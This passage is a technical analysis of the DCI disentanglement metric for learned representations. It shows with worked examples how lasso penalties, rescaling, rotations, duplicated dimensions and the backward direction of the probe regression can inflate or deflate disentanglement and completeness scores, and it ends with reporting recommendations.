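A rotation of only five degrees takes $D$ from 1 to 0.60. Because the entropy function rises most steeply near zero, the first small amount of mixing lowers $D$ far more than later mixing does. Between 20 and 45 degrees the representation becomes much more mixed, but $D$ falls only slightly because it is already close to zero. A representation that is very close to aligned can therefore score 0.6. A strong enough L1 penalty can soften the effect by setting the small coefficients to zero.

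This dependence on axes is appropriate for measuring alignment, because people name individual dimensions. But when nothing in the training favours the right axes, the score depends partly on luck. Eastwood and Williams discuss the case in which the data depend on a linear combination of factors with a spherically symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussians with equal variances. Rotating this distribution leaves it unchanged, so without labels a model cannot distinguish the true factors from a rotated version of them.

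They conclude that in this case informativeness remains valid but disentanglement and completeness do not, since both depend on an arbitrary rotation. One could use the labels to find the best rotation before computing the scores, but Eastwood and Williams decided against this because they wanted to evaluate models that would have no access to the factors when in use. Without this rotation, two training runs that learn the same information could receive very different values of $D$, so comparing two models from one run each would be unreliable.

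Some rotations also don't make a representation harder for people to understand. GlanceNets (Marconato et al.) remarks that rotating a coordinate system gives another intuitive coordinate system. But $D$ treats switching from axes along the image's edges to axes along its diagonals the same as a rotation that mixes size with colour.

### The regression runs backwards

In the rotation example, each row of $B$ matches what its dimension contains, but this is a special property of rotations. In general, row $j$ of the mixing matrix $A$ describes what dimension $M_j$ contains, while the probe learns the map from the dimensions back to the factors. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the regression coefficients approximate the inverse of the map from factors to representation. The inverse of a matrix can have a very different pattern of zeros from the matrix itself.

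The simplest example has two dimensions:

$$M_1 = G_1, \qquad M_2 = G_1 + G_2.$$

Let $G_1$ be size and $G_2$ be position. $M_1$ is a perfect size dimension, and $M_2$ mixes size with position. To recover the factors, the probe has to solve the two equations:

$$G_1 = M_1, \qquad G_2 = M_2 - M_1.$$

| Dimension | Contents | Coefficients for size and position | Row of $B$ | $D_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
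| $M_1$ | size | 1, −1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| $M_2$ | size + position | 0, 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The clean dimension, $M_1$, gets the worst possible score, and the mixed dimension, $M_2$, gets the best. Although $M_1$ contains no information about position, the probe needs it to predict position because subtracting it removes size from $M_2$. Rescaling $M_2$ to variance 1 raises its coefficient to 1.41 but doesn't change either row score. With a small penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$, the two coefficients on $M_1$ are 0.99 and 0.97 in absolute value, so its score is still practically 0.

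The overall score is about 0.41, which correctly indicates some mixing. But a researcher who used the row scores to choose which dimension to show people would discard the dimension that means "size" and keep the one that doesn't mean "position".

The same problem has long affected brain imaging, where researchers train linear classifiers to predict what a person is doing from many measurement channels. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes one channel that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and a second that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so both get weights of the same size. In another example, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best classifier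 still gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and this raises the correlation to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish *backward models*, which compute the signals of interest from the measurements, from *forward models*, which describe how the signals show up in the measurements. DCI's probe is a backward model. For a linear backward model with signed coefficients $W$, they prove that the corresponding forward model is unique and equals

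$$A = \Sigma_M \, W \, \Sigma_{\hat G}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_M$ is the covariance matrix of the dimensions and $\Sigma_{\hat G}$ that of the predicted factors. If the predictions are uncorrelated with one another, this amounts to the covariance of each dimension with each predicted factor, up to a constant for each factor. In the two-dimensional example, it gives $M_1$ the row $(1, 0)$ and $M_2$ the row $(1, 1)$, before any rescaling. Applying DCI's entropy formula to these rows would give $M_1$ a score of 1 and $M_2$ a score of 0, as it should.

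Published versions of linear DCI don't include this conversion, but it requires only quantities that the computation already produces. It does depend on a good probe, since Haufe and colleagues stress that the forward model is only as correct as the backward model behind it. They also note that the conversion is unnecessary if the channels are uncorrelated with one another and so are the extracted signals, because the weights are then proportional to the forward patterns. A researcher can therefore check the correlations between dimensions before trusting the row scores. In the example, $M_1$ and $M_2$ have a correlation of 0.71.

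A more flexible probe does not remove the difficulty. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, constructed a classification problem with three inputs,

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d,$$

in which the correct label depends only on the sign of the product $s_1 s_2$. The third input has no bearing on the label, but the best classifier uses it to remove $d$ from the other two. Three common explanation methods, LIME, KernelSHAP and plain gradients, all gave $x_3$ substantial importance. A method based on the forward model reduced its importance to almost zero. Their result concerns explanations of single predictions, so it doesn't apply directly to the feature importances of tree-based DCI, but those also measure how useful a dimension is for predicting a factor. Usefulness for prediction is what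 leads to the wrong answer in all of these examples.

### Why a perfect score avoids this problem

If there are as many dimensions as factors, a perfect score rules out such reversals. If $D = 1$ and the probe predicts every factor perfectly, each dimension contributes to at most one factor, and each factor needs at least one dimension. With $K$ dimensions and $K$ factors, every factor must then have exactly one dimension to itself, so each row and column of the coefficient matrix has a single non-zero entry.

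The inverse of such a matrix has the same form. For instance, if

$$G_1 = 2M_2, \qquad G_2 = -4M_1,$$

then

$$M_1 = -\tfrac14 G_2, \qquad M_2 = \tfrac12 G_1.$$

Eastwood and colleagues prove that if $D = C = 1$ and the linear predictions are perfect, every dimension is a multiple of one factor. They add that the multiples must be 1 or −1 when all dimensions and factors have variance 1. The representation is then identical to the factors, apart from their order and signs.

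Slight mixing lowers the score slightly, but the purer variable can still get the lower row score. Suppose $M_1$ is size and $M_2$ is position plus a tenth of size. The probe predicts position as $M_2 - 0.1\,M_1$, so the row for $M_1$ is $(1, 0.1)$ and scores 0.56, while $M_2$ scores 1. The overall $D$ of 0.77 correctly suggests that the representation is fairly close to aligned, but $M_1$ has the lower row score even though the impurity is in $M_2$.

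The argument fails when there are more dimensions than factors. To adapt the heartbeat example, let $M_1$ be size plus brightness, $M_2$ brightness and $M_3$ position, with labels for size and position only. The probe computes size as $M_1 - M_2$. Each row has one non-zero entry and the predictions are perfect, so $D = 1$. But $M_1$ mixes size with brightness, and $M_2$ contains nothing about size even though its only non-zero coefficient is for size. Completeness is 0.69, almost the same as for the two harmless copies of size in the earlier table. $D$, $C$ and the accuracy therefore barely distinguish an aligned representation with copies from one that is not aligned.

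### What the weighted average hides

The overall $D$ weights each dimension by the sum of its coefficients, so a few strong dimensions can dominate it. Sepliarskaia and colleagues illustrate this with the matrix

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.01 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first dimension is clean. The second has shares of 0.1 and 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.53, but its weight is only 0.09. The overall score is therefore 0.957, even though one of the two dimensions is noticeably mixed and the probe hardly uses the representation to predict the second factor. They take this as proof that DCI can give a high score to an entangled representation.

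This criticism applies more to $D$ alone than to the full set of scores. If these are lasso coefficients and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, a coefficient of 0.09 means the probe explains less than 1% of the second factor's variance. The accuracy score would show this if the paper reports it for each factor.

Averaging also hides differences between dimensions of equal weight. The two matrices below have the same overall score, with three factors and three dimensions:

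| | First matrix | Second matrix |
|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | (1, 0, 0) | (0.91, 0.045, 0.045) |
| $M_2$ | (0, 1, 0) | (0.045, 0.91, 0.045) |
| $M_3$ | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.045, 0.045, 0.91) |
| $D$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Taken at face value, the first matrix describes two dimensions that people could name and a third that they couldn't. In the second, all three dimensions have an obvious main factor and a small impurity. An application that shows people only two concepts might work well with the first representation, while one that needs all three would do better with the second. If a paper reports only the average, readers can't tell which kind of representation it describes. Listing the row scores would help, but those scores can be attached to the wrong dimensions. It is safer to publish the signed coefficients together with the covariances of the dimensions and of the predicted factors, so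 that anyone can compute the forward model.

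## How much do the penalty and the scaling change the score?

The same dimension can score 0.19 or 1 depending on $\lambda$, the strength of the L1 penalty. Changing the units of one factor can raise a dimension's score from 0 to above 0.5. Both $\lambda$ and the factors' units therefore matter when interpreting a published score. The calculations below assume standardised, uncorrelated dimensions unless stated otherwise.

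### Chance coefficients

The penalty is meant to remove coefficients that arise by chance. Suppose a representation has ten dimensions. Five of them each track one of five independent factors with a correlation of 0.9, and the other five are noise. With unlimited data, $M_1$ would have a coefficient of 0.9 for size and exactly 0 for the other four factors. With 500 pairs of images and labels, ordinary least squares also gives $M_1$ nonzero coefficients for those four factors, averaging about 0.016 in magnitude.

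Even small chance coefficients lower the score noticeably, because entropy rises steeply near zero. The row $(0.9, 0.016, 0.016, 0.016, 0.016)$ scores only 0.79, although $M_1$ encodes nothing but size. Chance coefficients shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so even 10,000 pairs raise the score only to 0.94. Completeness is lower still, about 0.69 with 500 pairs and 0.90 with 10,000, because each column contains chance coefficients from nine other dimensions.

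With 500 pairs, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.06$ would set nearly all of these chance coefficients to zero and lower the real one only from 0.9 to 0.84. But the penalty treats small coefficients the same way whether they come from chance or from real mixing.

### How the penalty can produce a good score

When the dimensions are standardised and uncorrelated, the lasso problem separates into one small problem per coefficient. If $c$ is the least-squares coefficient, the lasso minimises

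$$\tfrac12 (w - c)^2 + \lambda |w|.$$

Take a positive $c$. For positive $w$, the slope of this expression is $w - c + \lambda$, which is zero at $w = c - \lambda$. If $c$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the slope is positive for every positive $w$, so the minimum is at zero. Negative coefficients behave the same way with the sign reversed, which gives the *soft-threshold rule*:

$$|w| = \max(|c| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

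The lasso reduces the absolute value of every coefficient by $\lambda$, stopping at zero. Small coefficients therefore lose a larger proportion than large ones, which makes the row more concentrated.

In a hypothetical example with $K = 2$, one dimension has least-squares coefficients of 0.9 for size and 0.3 for position. No other dimension carries information about either factor.

| $\lambda$ | Coefficients | $D_j$ | $R^2$ for size | $R^2$ for position |
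|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.6, 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |

The representation is the same in every row of the table. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the dimension gets a perfect score because the probe no longer uses it to predict position. At this and larger values of $\lambda$, the probe predicts the average position for every image. The accuracy score worsens only slightly because the probe already predicted position poorly. In the 2018 units, the relative error for position rises from 0.95 to 1.

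The loss of accuracy is a clearer warning when the mixed dimensions contain all the information, but it is still easy to miss. Rotating size and position by five degrees gave $D = 0.60$ and $R^2 = 1$ without a penalty. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ sets the small coefficients of 0.09 to zero, which raises $D$ to 1 and lowers $R^2$ only to 0.98. With a rotation of 18 degrees, $D$ reaches 1 at a penalty of about 0.32. $R^2$ is still 0.80 there, which many readers would consider a good fit.

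One could defend ignoring a five-degree rotation, since people would probably still name the dimensions correctly. In that case $\lambda$ acts as a tolerance for mixing. This tolerance should be a deliberate choice and the same for all models in a comparison.

### Scores for pure noise

The penalty can even make noise look structured. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) built artificial representations with eight dimensions for eight factors and gradually replaced the factors with random noise, using 20,000 samples and averaging over 100 random seeds. When only noise was left, lasso-based DCI still gave disentanglement and completeness scores above 0.3, while most other measures were near 0.

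Their explanation is that the penalty sets some of the chance coefficients to zero and leaves others as the only non-zero entries in their rows. As a rough calculation, with 20,000 standardised samples, chance coefficients have a standard deviation of about 0.007. A penalty of 0.01 would leave about one in six of them non-zero, or ten of the 64 entries in $B$. Many rows would then have a single non-zero entry and a score of 1. Without the penalty, all 64 entries would be small and of broadly similar size, and $D$ would be about 0.12.

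A lasso-based $D$ of 0.3 may therefore be meaningless. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random representation next to the real one, and keeping the number of dimensions far below the number of samples. In their tests, noise had a DCI score near zero when samples were plentiful, but those tests appear to have used a non-linear probe. Since the lasso fails even with 2,500 samples per dimension, its score on a random representation needs measuring even when the data seem ample.

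### Ways of setting the penalty

Choosing $\lambda$ by validation error, as Eastwood and Williams did, guards against the worst distortions. In the table above, each coefficient that the lasso shrinks without removing lowers $R^2$ by $\lambda^2$. With plenty of data, the best prediction therefore comes from a penalty near zero, and the dimension would keep its low score of 0.19.

With less data, the best penalty balances this loss against the benefit of removing noise. In the example with ten dimensions and 500 pairs, it is about 0.022. This is too weak to remove the chance coefficients from about a quarter of the irrelevant dimensions, but those that remain are small, and the typical score for $M_1$ rises from 0.79 to about 0.96. Choosing $\lambda$ for prediction therefore works fairly well for $D$ too, although it isn't designed to find the correct pattern of zeros.

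It also makes the penalty depend on the model. A noisier representation has larger coefficients that arise by chance and tends to get a larger $\lambda$, which also removes more of its real mixing. If each factor has its own $\lambda$, the lasso also subtracts different amounts from entries in the same row.

A fixed penalty, such as the 0.01 in the GlanceNets paper, is the same for every model. But it doesn't adapt to the sample size, and its strength depends on the units of the data.

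*Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function with Generative Modeling* (Vafaii, 2023), a doctoral thesis, dropped the penalty. It compares networks that learn from simulated patterns of visual motion. The networks have 420 dimensions, and the main dataset has 11 factors. Vafaii started with the lasso, found that its penalty strongly affected the DCI scores, and switched to ordinary linear regression with *permutation importance*, which measures how much the accuracy drops after randomly shuffling the values of one dimension across images. The regressions were fitted on 75,000 images, so chance coefficients were a smaller concern than they would be in most studies.

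This removes $\lambda$ but also changes the score. Shuffling a standardised dimension with coefficient $w$ replaces its contribution $wM_j$ with an unrelated value of the same variance, which adds $2w^2$ to the mean squared error. The importances are therefore proportional to the squared coefficients. Our dimension with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.3 now has shares of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.75 and 0.25, and its score rises from 0.19 to 0.53.

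Squaring makes chance coefficients so small that the row for $M_1$ in the example with 500 pairs scores about 0.99 without any penalty. But it also makes real mixing look milder, so these scores are not comparable with those from absolute coefficients. Shuffling does not solve the problem from the previous section, where the probe must subtract a clean dimension from a mixed one. Shuffling the clean dimension disrupts that subtraction, so the clean dimension still appears important for both factors.

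### Duplicated dimensions

So far the dimensions have been uncorrelated. At the opposite extreme, two dimensions are identical. Suppose $M_1$ and $M_2$ both equal size, and $M_3$ equals position. When predicting size, the lasso solution satisfies $w_1 + w_2 = 1 - \lambda$. Every split of this sum into two non-negative coefficients gives the same predictions and penalty, so the solution is not unique.

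*Ridge regression*, which penalises squared coefficients, has a single solution. For a fixed sum $w_1 + w_2$, the penalty $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is smallest when the weights are equal, so ridge splits the sum evenly between them.

| Split of the weight for size | $D$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| All on one copy | 1 | 1 |
| Three quarters and one quarter | 1 | 0.74 |
| Even | 1 | 0.68 |

$D$ stays at 1, as it did for the noisy copies earlier, while $C$ depends on an arbitrary choice. Carbonneau and colleagues saw this in an experiment where they encoded four factors twice each, then two factors four times each. The lasso gave a completeness of 1.0 in both cases, as if there were no copies. A random forest gave 0.7 and 0.4, close to the 0.67 and 0.33 that an even split would give.

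This is more likely due to the fitting algorithm than to the penalty, which Carbonneau and colleagues give as the cause. Common lasso software updates one coefficient at a time, starting from zero, so the first copy gets all the weight and there is nothing left for the second to explain. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that the penalty encourages the lasso to discard redundant dimensions, but for exact copies the penalty is the same however the weight is split between them. Adding a small ridge penalty to the lasso would make the solution unique and split the weight evenly.

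Copies of mixed dimensions are a bigger problem because $D$ can change too. For example, a representation might contain two copies each of size + position and size − position. The probe for size can use the first copy of each, and the probe for position the second. Every row then has one non-zero entry, so $D = 1$ with almost perfect predictions, although all four dimensions are fully mixed. If both probes use the same copies, $D = 0$. Software that updates the dimensions in a fixed order would give 0, but software that updates them in random order could give either result.

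Exact copies are rare in trained networks, but strongly correlated dimensions are common, and a new sample of images can shift weight between them. Whether this matters depends on how the importances are used. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) distinguishes between selecting inputs and interpreting a model. Selection is based on what each input adds to all the others, so an exact copy gets no credit, whereas someone interpreting the model may want to credit every input that carries the signal.

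DCI is meant for interpretation, and someone looking at two copies of size would want to know that both mean size. A lasso that drops one of them hides this. Du and colleagues propose a method that converts the inputs into independent components, measures the importance of each component, and distributes that importance back over the original inputs. In the linear case with normally distributed inputs, two copies receive equal importance however the regression splits its coefficients. This importance measure could replace $|w|$ in $B$, but that would define another version of the score.

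### The units of dimensions and factors

If we multiply all the values of a dimension by ten, an unpenalised regression divides the coefficients in its row of $B$ by ten. The shares within the row stay the same, and so does $D_j$. But the row's weight in the average and its share of each column both fall.

For instance, the rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ have scores of 1 and 0 and equal weights, so $D = 0.5$ and $C = 0.54$. Multiplying the second dimension by ten turns its row into $(0.05, 0.05)$. $D$ rises to 0.91 and $C$ to 0.86, although the representation contains the same information.

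Multiplying a factor by ten multiplies its column by ten. This leaves completeness unchanged but alters every row that uses the factor. For example, the row $(0.5, 0.5)$ becomes $(0.5, 5)$, and its score rises from 0 to 0.56.

Standardising removes both effects. Making each column add up to 1, as Eastwood and colleagues do, also cancels the units of the factors, but not those of the dimensions. Neither step helps if people disagree about which quantities to treat as factors. In Vafaii's thesis, one dimension encoded the speed of the observer's own motion, regardless of direction. That dimension's disentanglement score was 0.38 when the factors were the velocity's components along fixed axes, and 0.81 when they were speed and direction.

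### Scaling to a range, and outliers

Scaling to the range from 0 to 1, as Marconato and colleagues did, changes the meaning of $\lambda$. If a dimension has standard deviation $s_M$ and a factor has standard deviation $s_G$, then a penalty of $\lambda$ on the rescaled data has the same effect as

$$\lambda_{\text{std}} = \frac{\lambda}{s_M\, s_G}$$

on standardised data. Values between 0 and 1 have small standard deviations, so the equivalent penalty is larger than it looks. The table assumes the lasso formula given earlier, with $\lambda = 0.01$.

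| Dimension | Factor | $s_M$ | $s_G$ | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Present in half the images | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Uniform | Uniform | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Uniform | Present in 2% of images | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Normal, 10,000 images | Uniform | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Uniform, with one outlier | Uniform | 0.03 | 0.29 | 1.1 |

On this scale, a penalty of 0.01 would therefore be enough to give the five-degree rotation a perfect score when the dimension and factor are uniformly distributed. The penalty has a stronger effect on dimensions with long tails, because they have a smaller standard deviation after rescaling.

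The last line of the table shows the effect of a single bad image. Suppose a dimension normally takes values from 0 to 1 and encodes a factor perfectly, but one image in 10,000 has a value of 10. Rescaling to the full range squeezes the values for all the other images into the bottom tenth. The equivalent penalty then exceeds 1, the largest possible correlation, so the lasso sets the coefficient to zero and the dimension disappears from $B$. Without a penalty, the dimension's coefficients instead become about nine times larger, which increases its weight in $D$. Standardising is much less sensitive to this outlier, which raises the standard deviation by only about 5%.

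### Binary concepts

Many human concepts, such as eyeglasses in a photograph, are either present or absent. Linear regression can treat such a label as a number, 0 or 1, but logistic regression is the usual choice. The CelebA matrix of Marconato and colleagues combines logistic regression coefficients with coefficients from a lasso for hair type.

Linear and logistic regression give coefficients of different sizes even when the relationships are equally strong. Suppose a normally distributed dimension has a correlation of 0.61 with a numerical factor and the same correlation with a yes-or-no label whose two values are equally common. Two linear regressions on standardised data give the row $(0.61, 0.61)$ and a score of 0. If we use logistic regression for the label, its coefficient is about 2, so the row becomes $(0.61, 2)$ and the score rises to 0.22.

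The gap widens as predictions improve. A linear coefficient on standardised, uncorrelated data cannot exceed 1, but a logistic coefficient grows without limit when a dimension separates the two classes perfectly, and only the penalty keeps it finite. For a dimension that is 1 whenever the concept is present and −1 otherwise, with both equally common, the coefficient is

$$w = \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} - 1\right).$$

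For a well-predicted binary concept, the weight is 2.2 at $\lambda = 0.1$, 4.6 at 0.01 and 6.9 at 0.001. The lasso coefficients for a well-predicted numerical concept at the same penalties are 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999. Weakening the penalty therefore barely changes the numerical concept's coefficient but keeps increasing the binary concept's weight.

The same number can also stand for different penalties. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the lasso takes a penalty strength, while logistic regression takes an inverse strength that multiplies the sum of the errors over all images. Someone reproducing "$\lambda = 0.01$" with logistic regression might enter 0.01 or its reciprocal, 100. With 10,000 images, entering 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.01 on the average error, while entering 100 gives 0.000001.

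Using linear regression for every concept would keep the coefficients in the same units, but the probe would fit binary labels somewhat less well. The alternative is to normalise the columns. Hair type has to be handled separately, because a lasso can predict it only as a number, and numbering black, brown and blonde in a different order would change the coefficients.

### What to report

Eastwood and Williams published their code, data and the scores for each dimension and factor, but their paper does not list the penalties they selected. To let others reproduce a linear DCI score, a paper needs to state:

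- how it codes and rescales the factors and dimensions, and what it does with outliers;
- the exact function that each regression minimises, the value of $\lambda$ for each factor and the method of choosing it;
- the software and the order in which it updates the coefficients, if any dimensions are nearly identical;
- whether it normalises the columns of $B$, and how it combines linear and logistic coefficients;
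- the number of dimensions and factors, and the number of pairs for fitting, validation and testing;
- the score of a random representation with the same dimensions and sample size.

Carbonneau and colleagues add that papers should report each factor separately and give the mean and standard deviation over repeated measurements of the same representation. Repetition matters for the lasso because the selected $\lambda$ can change with the validation sample.

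The most informative addition would be a plot of $D$ and each factor's $R^2$ over a range of penalties. If $D$ rises quickly and then levels off while every $R^2$ stays steady, the penalty is mostly removing coefficients that were nonzero by chance. If $D$ keeps rising as some factor's $R^2$ falls towards zero, the improvement comes from a probe that is losing its ability to predict that factor.

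## Does a high score prove that the representation is aligned?

A perfect score proves alignment if the representation has exactly as many dimensions as there are factors, but only for the labelled factors and the kinds of images in the test data. Most networks' representations have more dimensions than that and score below 1, so this proof rarely applies to published results.

### What a perfect score proves

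Marconato and colleagues justify linear DCI with one observation, which they state without proof. If a linear map predicts the factors accurately, and each dimension helps to predict at most one factor, then the representation satisfies both D1 and D2. In the simplest case, the probe for size is exact and uses only $M_1$:

$$\text{size} = b + w\,M_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M_1 = \frac{\text{size} - b}{w}.$$

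$M_1$ then depends only on size, as D1 requires, and the relationship is linear, which satisfies D2. However, an aligned representation can score lower if it depends on its factors nonlinearly.

We can turn the equation around only because it contains a single dimension. If the probe computes size as $M_1 - M_2$, the equation doesn't tell us what either dimension contains. The theorem by Eastwood and colleagues mentioned earlier excludes this case. It says that the representation equals the factors, apart from their order and signs, if $K = L$, all dimensions and factors have mean 0 and variance 1, a linear probe predicts every factor exactly, and $D = C = 1$. The proof takes four steps:

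1. $D$ is a weighted average of row scores that cannot exceed 1. If $D = 1$, every row of $B$ that isn't all zeros has entropy 0, so it has a single non-zero entry.
2. In the same way, $C = 1$ means that every column has a single non-zero entry.
3. The $K$ columns therefore contain $K$ non-zero entries, no two of them in the same row. Since there are only $K$ rows, none is empty.
4. Each factor now satisfies $G_i = w_{ji} M_j$ for its own dimension $j$. Both sides have variance 1, so $w_{ji}^2 = 1$ and $M_j = \pm G_i$.

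The published proof passes over rows of zeros, whose scores are undefined, but the count in step 3 shows that none can occur.

Completeness is unnecessary, because when there are as many dimensions as factors, the earlier pairing argument needs only $D = 1$ and exact predictions. Exact predictions let us solve for $M_j$, and $K = L$ ensures that every dimension is used and that the probe has no spare dimension to subtract. Standardising only restricts the multiples to 1 and −1. A lasso never predicts quite exactly, since its coefficients for a perfectly aligned representation are $1 - \lambda$, but with $\lambda = 0.01$ it still reaches an $R^2$ of 0.9999.

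For non-linear probes, Eastwood and colleagues prove the weaker result that each dimension is an invertible function of one factor. This does not guarantee D2, since the scrambled size dimension from the first section is also invertible. Their proof requires that a dimension has zero importance only if the probe does not use it. Importance measures that average over images can violate this requirement, because a dimension that helps on some images and hurts on others may average to zero. A linear coefficient is zero exactly when the probe does not use the dimension, but an unused dimension may still contain plenty of information.

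### When the predictions are imperfect

$D$ and $C$ depend only on the relative sizes of the coefficients. Suppose $M_1$ has a correlation of 0.1 with size, $M_2$ has a correlation of 0.1 with position, and the two dimensions are otherwise unrelated to either factor. The coefficient matrix is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so $D = C = 1$, while $R^2$ is 0.01 for both factors. Almost all the variance of $M_1$ could come from the brightness of the background, and someone who named it "size" would be wrong.

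High probe accuracy limits how much of a second concept a dimension can contain, but does not rule one out. Suppose $M_1$ is 0.95 times size plus 0.32 times brightness, and nobody has labelled brightness. The probe predicts size with an $R^2$ of 0.90, and $D$ is still 1. Replacing brightness with random noise of the same variance would leave every score unchanged, even though the definition of alignment allows independent noise in a dimension but not a second concept. When a probe predicts a factor from one dimension, a share $1 - R^2$ of that dimension's variance has no linear relationship with the factor. Linear DCI does not show whether that share comes from noise, a nonlinear relationship with the factor, or an unlabelled concept.

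### Factors missing from the representation

Joshi and colleagues tested DCI and several other measures in cases where they knew the right answer. They simulated factors and built representations directly from them, without training any networks, so any wrong score was due to the measure. The February 2026 preprint of the study, which appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August, combines four kinds of data with nine kinds of representation. The factors are independent, correlated, or linked by an exact rule, in which one factor determines another or two factors jointly determine a third. The representations include perfect copies of the factors, curved copies, linear mixtures and pure noise, and some have too few or too many dimensions. The simulations use 2 to 20 factors, up to 200 dimensions and between 50 and 10,000 samples.

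Joshi and colleagues prove that if a representation copies some independent factors perfectly and omits the rest, its $D$ and $C$ both approach 1 as the sample grows. In the running example, a representation that copies size and position but omits colour has the rows $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. Its $D$ is 1 even though it violates D1, which requires at least one dimension for every factor that people understand. The accuracy is 0 for colour and averages two thirds across the three factors.

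Their plotted experiments disagree with this proof, since the disentanglement score falls steadily as they remove factors. A likely explanation is that the proof uses the importances as fitted, while the experiments used columns that add up to 1. Software for tree-based probes commonly scales importances this way, as DCI-ES does. A missing factor then counts as much as any other, even though its column contains nothing but chance. If $m$ of the $K$ factors remain and the chance importances spread evenly over the $m$ dimensions, the score becomes

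$$D = \frac{m}{K}\,\log_K m.$$

| Factors kept, out of ten | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ with coefficients as fitted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $D$ with columns that add up to 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0 |

Whether $D$ changes when a factor is missing therefore depends on the normalisation. It doesn't change in linear DCI as Eastwood and Williams defined it.

### More dimensions than factors

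If the representation has spare dimensions, a perfect score says nothing about the ones with zero weight. Let size and position be independent with mean 0, and let

$$M_1 = \text{size}, \qquad M_2 = \text{position}, \qquad M_3 = \text{size} \times \text{position}.$$

$M_3$ clearly mixes the two concepts. It is positive for large shapes on the right and small shapes on the left, and negative for the other combinations. But it has no correlation with size, because

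$$E[\text{size} \cdot M_3] = E[\text{size}^2]\;E[\text{position}] = 0,$$

and for the same reason it has none with position. The probe gives $M_3$ a coefficient of zero for both factors, so its row has no weight, and $D$, $C$ and $R^2$ all equal 1 if the penalty is negligible.

A less unusual spare dimension can also leave the score unchanged. $M_3$ could instead be the sum of size and position, rescaled to variance 1. The lasso fits size with a coefficient of $1 - \lambda$ on $M_1$, which leaves an error of $\lambda M_1$. Another dimension gets a non-zero coefficient only if its covariance with this error exceeds $\lambda$. The sum's covariance is only $0.71\lambda$, so the lasso ignores it too. Any dimension can mix concepts without affecting the score, as long as cleaner dimensions make it unnecessary for prediction.

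Whether this matters depends on how people use the representation. The definition by Marconato and colleagues covers only the dimensions that people are supposed to understand, so we could leave $M_3$ out of what we show them. In a concept-based classifier, though, an explanation lists each concept with its weight in the final decision, and the classifier may rely heavily on a dimension that the probe never used. Comparing the classifier's weights with the probe's would reveal this. Joshi and colleagues include a representation whose spare dimensions are non-linear functions of several factors, such as a product. It scored near 1 when there were twice as many dimensions as factors, and they classify it as disentangled.

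The dimensions that do have weight can also be mixed. Take independent size and position with variance 1, and four dimensions that each combine both factors:

| Dimension | Contents | Row of $B$ (size, position) |
|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 0.87 size + 0.5 position | (0.58, 0) |
| $M_2$ | 0.87 size − 0.5 position | (0.58, 0) |
| $M_3$ | 0.5 size + 0.87 position | (0, 0.58) |
| $M_4$ | −0.5 size + 0.87 position | (0, 0.58) |

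Adding $M_1$ and $M_2$ cancels position, and adding $M_3$ and $M_4$ cancels size. The probe could also compute size as $M_3 - M_4$, but the absolute values of the coefficients would then sum to 2 instead of 1.15, so the penalty rules this out. Every row has one non-zero entry and the predictions are practically perfect, which gives $D = 1$, even though a quarter of each dimension's variance comes from its second factor. $C$ is 0.5, the same as for an aligned representation with two equally noisy copies of each factor.

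Unlike the duplicated mixtures in the previous section, this example has a unique lasso solution, so the result doesn't depend on the software. It probably also explains a finding by Joshi and colleagues, who mixed five factors linearly into representations of increasing size, using 1,000 samples. Disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although the larger representation was mixed in the same way. With more dimensions, the probes for different factors can more easily find separate sets of dimensions in which the unwanted factors cancel. The preprint describes the probe behind these scores as non-linear in most places and as a lasso in one appendix, but either kind could use this cancellation.

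For the four mixtures above, the covariance of each dimension with each factor reveals the problem. For example, $M_1$ has a covariance of 0.87 with size and 0.5 with position. This check misses the product, which is uncorrelated with every factor. Detecting the product requires a non-linear model that predicts the dimension from the factors, the reverse of what DCI does.

### Factors that determine one another

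Dependence between factors mostly causes the opposite error, a low score for an aligned representation. Joshi and colleagues argue that a tree-based probe gives $D < 1$ for a perfect copy of all the factors when one factor is the cube of another. Decision trees split the data at thresholds, and cubing preserves the order of the images, so for each split on one dimension there is an equally good split on the other. The trees may therefore use either dimension, or both, to predict the two factors. If they divide the importance evenly between the two dimensions, or always use the same one, $D$ is 0.83 with five factors, 0.94 with ten and 0.98 with twenty. The score also drops in Joshi and colleagues' simulations, and the drop shrinks but does not vanish as the number of factors grows from 5 to 20.

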